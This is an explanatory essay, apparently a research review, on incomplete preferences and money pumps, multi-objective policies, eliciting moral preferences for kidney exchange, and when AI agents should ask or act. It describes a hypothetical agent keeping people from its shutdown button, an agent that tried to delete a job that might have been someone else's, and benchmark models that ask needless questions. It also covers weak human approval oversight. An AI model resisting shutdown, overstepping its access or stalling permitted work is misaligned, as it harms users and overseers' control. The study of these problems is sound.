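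Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule for whole plans. The agent lists the plans it now finds acceptable and follows any that was not previously dominated by another on the list. Petersen proves that this protects the agent from sure losses if its preferences contain no cycles. The protection holds both for an agent that plans afresh at each step and for one that reasons backwards from the end, and in most cases it extends to uncertain outcomes. Simply choosing a plan and keeping to it regardless also prevents sure losses but, unlike Petersen's rule, may require the agent to act against its preferences later.

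The main drawback of these rules is that the agent's choices depend on its history. A car that has passed up A+ must choose C over A, while another car that began the day with C may take either. An investigator who sees only the two cars' current options and scores can't explain the difference, so each car has to log what it turned down. Designers must also decide how long to keep this record and whose choices it covers, since an option that one customer passed up shouldn't restrict the next. A car that loses its record in a restart is vulnerable to the pump again.

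### Whether the gaps survive

A car that always refuses A after giving up A+ looks like one that prefers C. Petersen considers whether the rule makes an agent with incomplete preferences behave as if its preferences were complete. In his example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

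Petersen proves that if the agent discovers new decisions but no new options, its choice stays as open as before. If it discovers new options, some choices may close, but at least one option from each *comparability class* remains open. A comparability class is a group of options that the agent can compare with each other but not with any option outside the group. A+, A and A− form one class and C and C− another, so the car can always choose freely between the best of each.

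In a comment published with the article, a commenter objects that this answers the wrong question. On the commenter's reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown. If an agent picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might then try to keep people away from the button, and the fact that it could have picked another plan would be little reassurance. Similarly, a delivery car that has settled on C should still switch to A when its owner asks. Designers can ensure this by having the car treat the owner's request as a reason to make a new plan.

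In *Why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell are more sceptical that gaps in an agent's preferences can last. They argue that an agent that avoids dominated choices will end up without serious gaps, because otherwise it could do better by changing the bargain between its competing interests. The delivery car can make such a bargain when it repeats the same trip many times.

### When compromising every time is a mistake

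Suppose the car makes 100 trips and the scores add up. If it takes B every time, it gets 500 points on each objective. If it alternates between A and C, it gets 550 on each. Always taking B is therefore a dominated policy, even though B is undominated on each trip. Choosing among A, B and C at random, with equal probability, gives about 533 points on each objective on average.

According to *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2009 that in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the *convex hull* is enough to construct every Pareto-optimal policy when an agent may choose at random. The convex hull is the set of policies that no mixture of other policies dominates. For the delivery car, it contains A and C but not B. If the car takes A with probability p and C otherwise, its average scores are (2 + 7p, 9 − 7p), and varying p gives every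 point on the line between the scores of A and C.

Mixing helps here only because B lies below that line. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves a similar result for decisions that trade a decision-maker's benefit against fairness. Random policies extend the front exactly when the front of non-random policies dips below a straight line between two of its points. Mixing can also improve fairness by more than averaging the fairness of each choice would suggest. If two neighbourhoods take turns getting their parcels first, each day favours one of them, but over a month neither is worse off.

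An agent needs little randomness to mix policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies agents that move between a finite number of situations and care about long-run averages. The corners of the front are non-random policies. To reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners, the agent needs to randomize in at most one situation, and a formula gives the probability directly. For example, a delivery car could follow fixed rules everywhere except at one junction, where it chooses at random between the road for A and the road for C.

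Alternating is more reliable than tossing a coin. Over ten trips, a fair coin gives higher totals than B on both objectives only if A comes up exactly five times, which happens about 25 per cent of the time. Over 100 trips, the chance of beating B on both rises to about 87 per cent. Alternating guarantees the gain over any even number of trips, but the car has to store which route it took last.

History matters in another way when the owner doesn't simply add the objectives together. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that the best policy may then have to randomize or depend on more than the current situation, which an agent with one additive objective never needs. Suppose the owner wants the lower of the two running totals to be as high as possible. A car that looks one trip ahead always takes B, because B raises the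 lower total most, and has (10, 10) after two trips. A car that plans two trips ahead takes A and C and reaches (11, 11).

### When a good trip can't make up for a bad one

All of this assumes that only averages matter. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* notes that the usual Pareto front compares policies by their expected scores. It is therefore unsuitable for choosing a policy for the owner described earlier who judges each delivery separately.

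Safety often has to be judged trip by trip too. Suppose each trip on C has a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, while A and B have none. Over 1,000 trips, a car that alternates between A and C has about a 39 per cent chance of injuring at least one person, compared with zero for a car that always takes B. A higher average safety score doesn't help the injured cyclist, and A's wide margins probably benefited other people.

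If C can injure someone, we could argue that its safety score should have been far below 2. With a low enough score, alternating would no longer beat B on average. But to set that score, designers would have to say how many slightly safer trips are worth one injury, and many people would refuse to answer.

A constraint avoids the question because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, any policy that breaks one ranks below every policy that meets them all. The earlier safety threshold of 4 rules out C, and no mixture of A and B dominates B. The constraint has to apply to each trip, because alternating between A and C gives an average safety score of 5.5, which would meet a requirement that the average be at least 4.

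Mixing is therefore reasonable for delays, fuel use and small inconveniences, which tend to even out for each person. It is unacceptable when a single outcome is irreversible or when the people who bear the bad outcomes don't share in the good ones.

### Choosing before the outcome is known

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble in a single choice if its outcome is uncertain. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers people who have no preference between two options and still have none when one option is slightly improved. Philosophers call the resulting problem *opaque sweetening*.

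Suppose the car can load at one of two bays. A coin toss decided which bay has the parcels for A and which has those for C, and the car doesn't know the result. The left bay also offers a small bonus, which turns A into A+, or C into C+, which scores (2, 9.5).

| Coin | Left bay | Right bay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ | C |
| Tails | C+ | A |

Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the owner has no preference between the bays, so the car knows that the owner wouldn't prefer the left bay if they saw inside. But the left bay offers an even chance of A+ or C+, and the right bay an even chance of A or C. Under every weight, the left bay's expected total is 5.75 and the right bay's is 5.5.

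Hare's answer, as his title indicates, is to take the left bay. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) agree in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They defend *Stochastic Dominance*, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. The rival principle, *Statewise Maximality*, does not require an agent to prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which it prefers the first gamble's outcome. It therefore permits the right bay as well. Competitiveness, a criterion that Bales, Cohen and Handfield propose in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, also permits both bays.

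One argument for permitting either bay is that we should defer to what we would want with full information. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* rejects this argument. The car doesn't have full information, and it can't gain anything by choosing the right bay.

Repetition slowly strengthens the case for the bonus. With 100 such deliveries and a new toss for each, a car that always loads on the left will only about 24 per cent of the time do better on both objectives than one that always loads on the right. With 10,000 deliveries, it almost always will.

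Hare's own theory, prospectism, permits any option that does best in expectation under at least one acceptable way of completing the agent's preferences. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that the theory allows a series of choices that the agent knows will end in a loss. In the delivery car example, a weight of 0.4 permits the swap from A+ to C, and a weight of 0.6 permits the swap from C to A. An agent that follows Hare's theory therefore needs a rule about options it has passed up.

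Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, identifies a deeper conflict with a principle called Negative Dominance, which holds that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A car might have to choose between a coin toss that yields A or C and taking B for certain. Every acceptable weight gives the toss 5.5 and B 5, so a car that goes by the weights prefers the toss. This violates Negative Dominance, because the car prefers neither A nor C to B when neither beats B under every acceptable weight.

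Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is incompatible with *Independence* when incomplete preferences are sufficiently rich. Independence is the standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one you prefer. A designer must therefore give up at least one of the two. Keeping Negative Dominance seems better when the owner will live with the result of one toss, but preferring the toss is easier to defend when the car repeats the choice many times, because the owner then receives something close to the average.

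### Draws, formulas and reviewers over many decisions

Deb and colleagues' framework doesn't resolve these problems, because it selects actions only for the next time step. They list decisions over longer periods as future work. One of their test objectives penalizes actions that would make a car miss its exit within two time steps, so an objective can account for consequences slightly further ahead. But a car can still miss its exit by staying in the middle lane at every step, because avoiding a lane change makes each of those choices undominated.

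Comparing whole plans would reveal the mistake, but the number of plans grows quickly with the number of decisions. With three options at each of 20 decisions, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, plans before the designers eliminate any.

A car that chooses at random can avoid the money pump by drawing once among undominated plans and following the plan it draws. In the opening example, it could draw between keeping A+ and swapping it for C, refusing A in either case. If it repeats the same trip and only the averages matter, the draw should leave out B.

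A weighted sum with fixed positive weights avoids both problems. The car never accepts a swap that lowers its total, and maximizing the total on each trip also maximizes it over all trips. The car loses this protection if the weights change. A car that uses a weight of 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon will swap A+ for C and then C for A, so designers who keep adjusting the weights in response to new feedback can recreate the pump. Fixed formulas that favour B, such as picking the option with the best worst score, produce a dominated policy unless the car applies them to totals over many trips.

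Reviewing choices one at a time has the same weakness as making them one at a time. One reviewer may approve the swap from A+ to C, and another on the next shift may approve the swap from C to A, each judging correctly between the two options on the screen. A request for approval should therefore list the options the agent has already passed up. A careful reviewer may also approve B on every trip as a sensible compromise, without noticing that alternating would have served the owner better on both objectives. A reviewer who approves a policy for the whole month can see this advantage, but if the request shows only averages, they won't see that half the trips have a safety score of 2.

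## Do people's answers yield a ranking fit to use?

Before anyone can approve a single policy for many decisions, somebody has to supply the ranking it uses. The delivery car's owner could do this by answering questions, if the answers are consistent and nobody else has a claim to be asked. Researchers have tested both conditions with kidney exchanges, where equally good solutions are common and the choice between them decides who gets a transplant.

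### Ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when each has a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the exchange as a network in which each patient-donor pair is a point. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient.

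A closed loop of arrows is a possible swap. Exchanges usually allow at most two, three or four pairs in a loop, because all the operations must happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. The program looks for the combination of loops that gives the most transplants without using any pair twice.

Several combinations of swaps may give the same number of transplants. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have the reverse. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so two patients get a kidney and one doesn't. Which one misses out depends on details of the software, much as the delivery car's choice may depend on the order of its list.

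Freedman and colleagues used the public's preferences only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches again among the solutions that reach this number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never accepts fewer transplants to favour a particular kind of patient, because the survey didn't measure how many patients of one kind people consider worth one of another.

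### From survey answers to scores

To decide which facts about a patient could count, the researchers first recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person named four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, health-related behaviour 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. Having dependents came fourth with 18 mentions in favour, so the researchers kept the first three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

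Each attribute then got two possible values, which made eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. For every pair, each of 289 new participants chose which patient should receive the only available kidney, giving 8,092 choices in all.

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each profile. In this model, the probability that a person picks one profile over another is the first profile's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The last column below shows a second set of scores, which keeps the same order but spaces the profiles evenly.

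| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problem | Fitted score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
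| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Fitted scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that about 81 per cent of participants would pick the first patient over the second. They don't mean that saving the first is four times as important, since people can agree almost unanimously about a small difference. Freedman and colleagues raise this problem and tested the evenly spaced scores because of it.

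### How much the tie-break changed

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. Half of the matches fell through before the operation, as many do in real exchanges. Both programs matched about 61.7 per cent of the pairs. Without the scores, patients with any profile had roughly the same chance of a match. With the scores, the program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Since the overall rate hardly changed, the favoured patients gained transplants that other patients would otherwise have received.

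Nearly all of this effect fell on *underdemanded* pairs, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. These pairs are hard to match because type O patients can only receive kidneys from type O donors, and type AB donors can only give to type AB patients. The tie-break substantially raised or lowered these pairs' chances of being matched, while all other pairs did about as well as before.

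The exact scores hardly mattered, as the evenly spaced ones gave almost the same matches. If two solutions differ by one patient, any scores that rank the profiles in the same order select the same solution, but the gaps between scores can matter when the solutions differ by more. Suppose one solution treats patients with the first and last profiles in the table, and another treats patients with the second and third. The first solution has the higher total with the fitted scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second has the higher total with the evenly spaced ones (1.997 to 1.993). Such conflicts evidently had little effect in the simulation.

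Designers still need to choose weights carefully. Both sets of scores put the profiles in the same order, but the delivery car's weights apply to objectives instead, so a small change in them can reverse the order of A and C.

### Combining people who disagree

Giving each profile a single score hides disagreement among participants. The program always ranks a 30-year-old light drinker above an otherwise identical heavy drinker, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same survey to estimate how the importance of each attribute varies from person to person. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from the estimated distribution and uses it to score the possible recipients of the kidney from that pair's donor. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed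 group and don't reflect the donor's own views.

Freedman ran 50 simulations of this method, the single score and equal treatment. All three matched about 62 per cent of patients. She measured each recipient's rank in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 for the best of the eight profiles to 8 for the worst. The median rank was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with the single score and 4.06 with equal treatment.

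The method does better partly because the matches are judged by the same rankings the program was designed to satisfy. The more informative result is that patients with the top profile almost always got a match under the single score, while the drawn weights gave those with less popular profiles a better chance. This resembles John Broome's weighted lottery, except that a patient's chance depends on how many people favour their profile, which may not reflect the strength of their claim.

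The delivery car has the same problem if one of its two owners gives safety a weight of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1.

| Option | Value to the first owner | Value to the second owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 |

Their average weight is 0.5, at which A and C tie, although neither owner is indifferent between the two. Whichever of these the car takes, one owner gets only 2.7, while B would give both 5. Drawing one owner's weight at random doesn't lead to B either, since no weight ranks it first. To choose B, the car would need a further rule, such as making the worse-off owner as well off as possible. That rule requires a judgement about fairness between the owners, who were asked only about safety and time.

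If the car makes many trips, it can alternate between A and C and give each owner an average of 5.5 points. With only one trip, the conflict remains. The comparison also assumes that a point is worth the same to both owners, and we can't establish that by asking each owner about their own trade-offs.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the second owner claims a weight of 0 instead of 0.1, the average falls to 0.45 and the car takes C. The first owner can restore the tie by claiming a weight of 1. A majority vote between A and C removes this incentive, but if 51 people vote for A and 49 for C, the 49 still get A, which is worth 2.7 to them.

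Sometimes each person can have a separate result. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one language model to follow weights written at the start of a request, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method trains more on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. In tests with up to three objectives, it gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks. With such a model, there is no need to average people's preferences when the output affects only the person who asked for it. But one of the paper's examples attaches those weights to a question about how to make a bomb, where the user's preference about harmlessness shouldn't settle how much danger other people face.

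### Asking the same question again

Even with only one owner, and so no need to combine different people's answers, the owner's answers may change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

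The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

A figure of 86 per cent overstates how consistent people are. Someone who picks their usual patient 86 per cent of the time will contradict themselves about 24 per cent of the time when asked twice. The lowest possible score is also 50 per cent, because the usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average.

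Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73 per cent for models of two different people. Models of an artificial participant who followed one rule perfectly agreed on only 89 per cent, so the method itself accounts for some of the disagreement.

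People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes in their answers. The changes were most common when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close. This is a problem for any agent that tries to ask as few questions as possible, because the close comparisons that reveal the most about someone's weights are also the ones people answer least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the value of choosing questions this way depends on how much people's answers vary.

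In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to be worse when the training answers were older. These changes occurred within about two weeks, and an agent may rely on its owner's answers for years.

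Some of the changes were systematic, with many participants relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. An agent should follow their earlier answers if they were tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, an interview study with lay people, also questions the assumption that people have stable, well-defined moral preferences.

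Unstable answers do less damage to a public survey than to an agent with one owner. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial cases, one patient received 52.9 per cent of all choices, a lead they argue is hard to be certain of because people's answers are unstable. But if people slip equally often in both directions, the slips shrink the lead without reversing it. The bigger worry is that the survey had 52 participants, so the lead could depend on who happened to take part. An agent with one owner can't average out slips across many people, so it has to ask that owner again.

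### Answers from people who would rather not choose

In Freedman and colleagues' survey, people had to pick a patient every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether forcing a choice matters. They asked two groups 15 similar questions and gave only one group the extra option of letting a coin toss decide.

| | Could choose a coin toss | Had to pick a patient |
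|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 60 |
| Votes for the more popular patient | 581 | 751 |
| Votes for the less popular patient | 74 | 149 |
| Votes for a coin toss | 275 | none |

The coin toss received 30 per cent of the first group's votes. The more popular patients have 89 per cent support if we ignore those votes, and 77 per cent if we split each one equally between the two patients. The group that had to choose a patient gave them 83 per cent, and McElfresh and colleagues show that the differences are too large to be due to chance.

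If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin-toss votes would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who ask for a coin toss therefore seem to lean one way but don't want to decide. A forced survey doesn't record that reluctance, which may be the best sign that a human should make the choice.

An agent might try to avoid these difficulties by asking a language model what people would say. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) put the questions from several of these studies to nine models. The models' answers matched the majority's on the clear cases but often differed on the controversial ones. Many models also gave more weight to drinking than to age, the reverse of the human ranking, and they hardly ever chose the coin toss.

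Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The best one's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent on questions that allowed a coin toss. But more than 60 per cent of the trained models' coin tosses came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a toss. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer ones may do better, but no model can predict every answer if people sometimes contradict themselves.

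### The designers have preferences too

People who favour elicitation can accept these findings and reply that the alternative also relies on somebody's preferences. In the United States, a committee sets the weights for the national kidney exchange. Freedman and colleagues describe such weights as often opaque and ad hoc. The weights depend on which hospital registered a pair and whether the patient has previously donated an organ, among many other things. The stability studies tested lay people, so they give no reason to think that committee members would answer more consistently. Researchers who run a survey at least publish the questions and show how much people disagree.

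This is a good reply to anyone who would trust designers' weights without examining them, but it is less effective against a lottery. In the simulation, the program without scores gave every profile about the same chance of a match and treated just as many patients overall. Supporters of elicitation therefore also have to explain why a 70-year-old should have a lower chance than a 30-year-old. A majority in a survey doesn't settle that, and the participants' average age was 37, so they were typically much closer in age to the patients they favoured.

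Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff, and give the decision-makers access to expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

Designers can also choose to rely on elicited preferences only where they are firm. Boerstler and colleagues think one round of questions may be enough when the answer is clear to people, but that close and serious choices need repeated questions on different days. If the delivery car's owner says A on Monday and C on Thursday, the car should do more than record a weight of 0.5. It can show the owner both answers, as Keswani and colleagues suggest for people whose choices vary, and ask whether they changed their mind, made a mistake, or never had a firm preference.

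## Do agents ask at the right time, and do reviewers exercise judgement?

Asking the delivery car's owner to compare A and C again on Thursday is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the car does. Recent tests suggest that language models often ask even when the answer couldn't change what they do. Reviewers, meanwhile, approve nearly all of the requests they receive from agents, and in one experiment they approved most of the dangerous ones too.

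### A rule for when to ask

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose an exact rule. The agent lists every possibility that fits what it knows, such as every complete ranking the person might have or every objective they might want it to pursue. For each possibility, it works out which options would be acceptable. There are then three cases:

- If at least one option is acceptable under every possibility, the agent takes such an option.
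- If every possibility has an acceptable option, but no option is acceptable under all of them, the agent asks a question that separates the possibilities.
- If no option meets the constraints, the agent proposes the cheapest permitted change to the constraints, along with an action that the change would allow.

The delivery car can therefore act without asking even when it is unsure how much weight its owner puts on safety. If the weight could be 0.5 or 0.6, the car takes A, because A ties for best at 0.5 and is the single best action at 0.6.

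This trigger is almost the same as the one Wang proposed for detecting hard choices, except that Wang's weights are all acceptable, while here one is correct and the owner can say which. An owner who finds A and C incommensurable cannot say which weight is correct.

The rule also ignores how much the owner could lose. If the weight could be anything from 0.49 to 0.8, an owner who got A would lose at most 0.14 points. A car that minimizes the maximum regret would take A, but under this rule it has to ask.

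### Six problems about an apartment

In one group of tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, a small difference can determine whether the agent needs to ask a question. Four residents have to agree on one of four apartments, and each of them ranks all four. Apartment 1 is the only apartment that no resident ranks last.

| What the request says | What follows | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Make the least happy resident as happy as possible; one resident's order of apartments 1 and 3 is missing | 1 is best either way | take 1 |
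| The same, but that resident's order of 1 and 2 is missing | 1 or 2 is best, depending on the order | ask the resident |
| All rankings are known; the group wants either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices | both standards select 4 | take 4 |
| The same, but the group may also want to make the least happy resident as happy as possible | the third standard selects 1 | ask which standard |
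| Rent up to 10,000 and a commute of up to 18 minutes | only 3 qualifies | take 3 |
| Rent up to 7,000 and a commute of up to 18 minutes | none qualifies | propose a change |

In the first row, apartment 1 is the resident's second or third choice, so it is still nobody's last choice. In the second row, apartment 1 could be the resident's last choice, in which case apartment 2 would be nobody's last choice and would win. Both rows are missing the same amount of information, but only in the second could it change the outcome.

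In the fourth row, two of the three standards select apartment 4. The agent still has to ask, because nobody has said that agreement between most of the standards is enough to decide.

The last row has two correct answers. Raising the rent limit to 10,000 would allow apartment 3, and raising the commute limit to 52 minutes would allow apartment 4. The benchmark doesn't compare money with minutes, so neither change is better than the other. An agent that proposes only one has made a trade-off that the residents might have wanted to make themselves.

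### How often the models got it right

The main test contains 4,320 tasks. Besides apartments, they cover meeting times, the allocation of objects, and *stable matching*, or pairing members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In half of the tasks, the agent should simply act. Exact algorithms compute the right responses, and fixed programs check the models' answers.

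The tasks come in pairs, like the first two rows of the table, which makes it possible to detect a model that applies the same policy to every task. A model that asked or proposed a change every time could get half of the decisions right, but never both in a pair.

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Decisions right | Pairs with both right | Groups with all six right |
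|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 76.39% | 44.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.54% | 70.37% | 35.1% |

Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It went wrong on 14 per cent of those tasks, but on less than 1 per cent of the tasks that needed a question or a change to the constraints. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted. Gemini's errors were more balanced: it intervened needlessly 244 times and failed to intervene 119 times.

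Claude had the most trouble when it was unclear which standard the group wanted. It got both decisions right in 56 per cent of those pairs, compared with 81 per cent when a preference was missing and 91 per cent when the constraints varied. The pairs with an unclear standard are the closest match to the delivery car's situation, where nobody has fixed the secondary criterion. An agent with this weakness would often ask its owner to choose between two criteria that lead to the same route.

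### Spelling out the answer changed the decision

Astra recognised all 720 tasks in which nothing met the constraints, but none of its answers passed the full check, because the checking program read the resulting action from a field that Astra always left empty. This is mostly a fault in the test, since the original prompts didn't always explain exactly what an answer should contain.

Li and colleagues then gave three of the models 2,160 of the tasks in three versions. The first used the original prompt, the second described every field of the answer, and the third also included a request for evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model got both decisions right.

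| Model | Original prompt | Answer described in full | Description plus evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

The share of Astra's answers that passed the full check rose from 51 to 94 and then 97 per cent, which isn't surprising, since the later versions gave the model the checker's requirements. The improvement in the table is more interesting because it concerns only the choice to act, ask or propose a change. Unreadable answers can't explain that improvement, because the program could read all of Astra's answers in all three versions.

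A likely explanation is that the description guides how the model works out its answer as well as the answer itself. To write down the best option under each possible ranking, the model has to do the calculation the rule requires, and it can then check whether one option is best under every ranking.

The effect was larger in a separate set of 540 pairs, which Li and colleagues built so that both tasks in a pair shared certain superficial clues. Describing the answer raised Astra's share of correct pairs from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent overall, and from 43.9 to 97.8 per cent where the missing information was a preference.

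Other changes to the prompt were less reliable. A reminder about when to intervene helped only slightly once the prompt described the answer. Giving the models four ready-made answers to choose from helped Astra and Gemini, but Claude's share of correct pairs fell from 81.7 to 67.0 per cent, and it intervened needlessly almost twice as often. So a developer who wants fewer pointless questions should probably have the agent write out the best option under each possibility before it decides, and test whether this works for the model they are using.

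### What the benchmark leaves out

Since the wording of the prompt matters this much, each score applies to a model with a particular prompt. Astra's score of 92.57 per cent could have been several points higher with different instructions.

The tasks are also much simpler than real requests. Each has one source of uncertainty, and the prompt contains everything the model needs to list the possibilities. When a preference is missing, it has only two possible values. A delivery car would first have to detect that it lacked information about how its owner weighs the objectives, and it might also be uncertain about road conditions.

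The benchmark scores all errors equally. A needless question about an apartment takes a resident a few seconds to answer, while a needless deletion could destroy a company's data. An agent that asks too often may therefore be making the less harmful mistake, and the benchmark can't show whether Astra's caution is excessive in practice. The tasks also don't include anyone who is undecided, so every missing preference has a definite answer.

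Models can at least make good use of the answers they get. Astra intervened correctly, received a reply and reached the right final action in 99.07 per cent of 540 follow-up tasks that required a question or a change to the constraints.

### When a deployed agent stops to ask

Agents in use also make the opposite mistake of acting when they should ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user telling one of the company's own agents to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. In the terms of *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the agent should have asked because no single deletion was right under every reading of the request.

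Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops working of its own accord. Claude itself classified the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it stops. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches. Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11 per cent were to get approval for an action. Coding agents therefore already routinely offer people a choice among several workable options.

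Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Researchers could test this by recording which approach Claude would have taken and counting how often the user chose another. If users nearly always chose Claude's approach, most of these stops would be a waste of their time.

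### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August.

A high approval rate could mean that users approve without reading, or that careful users are supervising a good agent. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random also approves 97 per cent, but stops only about one of the dangerous ones. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know which commands they refused. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also ambiguous, since the agent may have improved, the users may have become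 less attentive, or different people may have started using the product.

The same users approve plans much less readily, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presents, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. Users may have views about the approach a plan sets out, and they see far fewer plans than commands in a session. The rejection rate suggests that people exercise judgement when a request gives them something to judge, but rejecting a plan may just be the easiest way to ask for a small revision.

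Many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about 10 sessions.

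Anthropic interprets this as a change of method as users gain experience, from checking every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). But 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which may have little to do with safety. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

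Harder tasks had less human supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Claude also made these classifications, without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

### An experiment with a planted command

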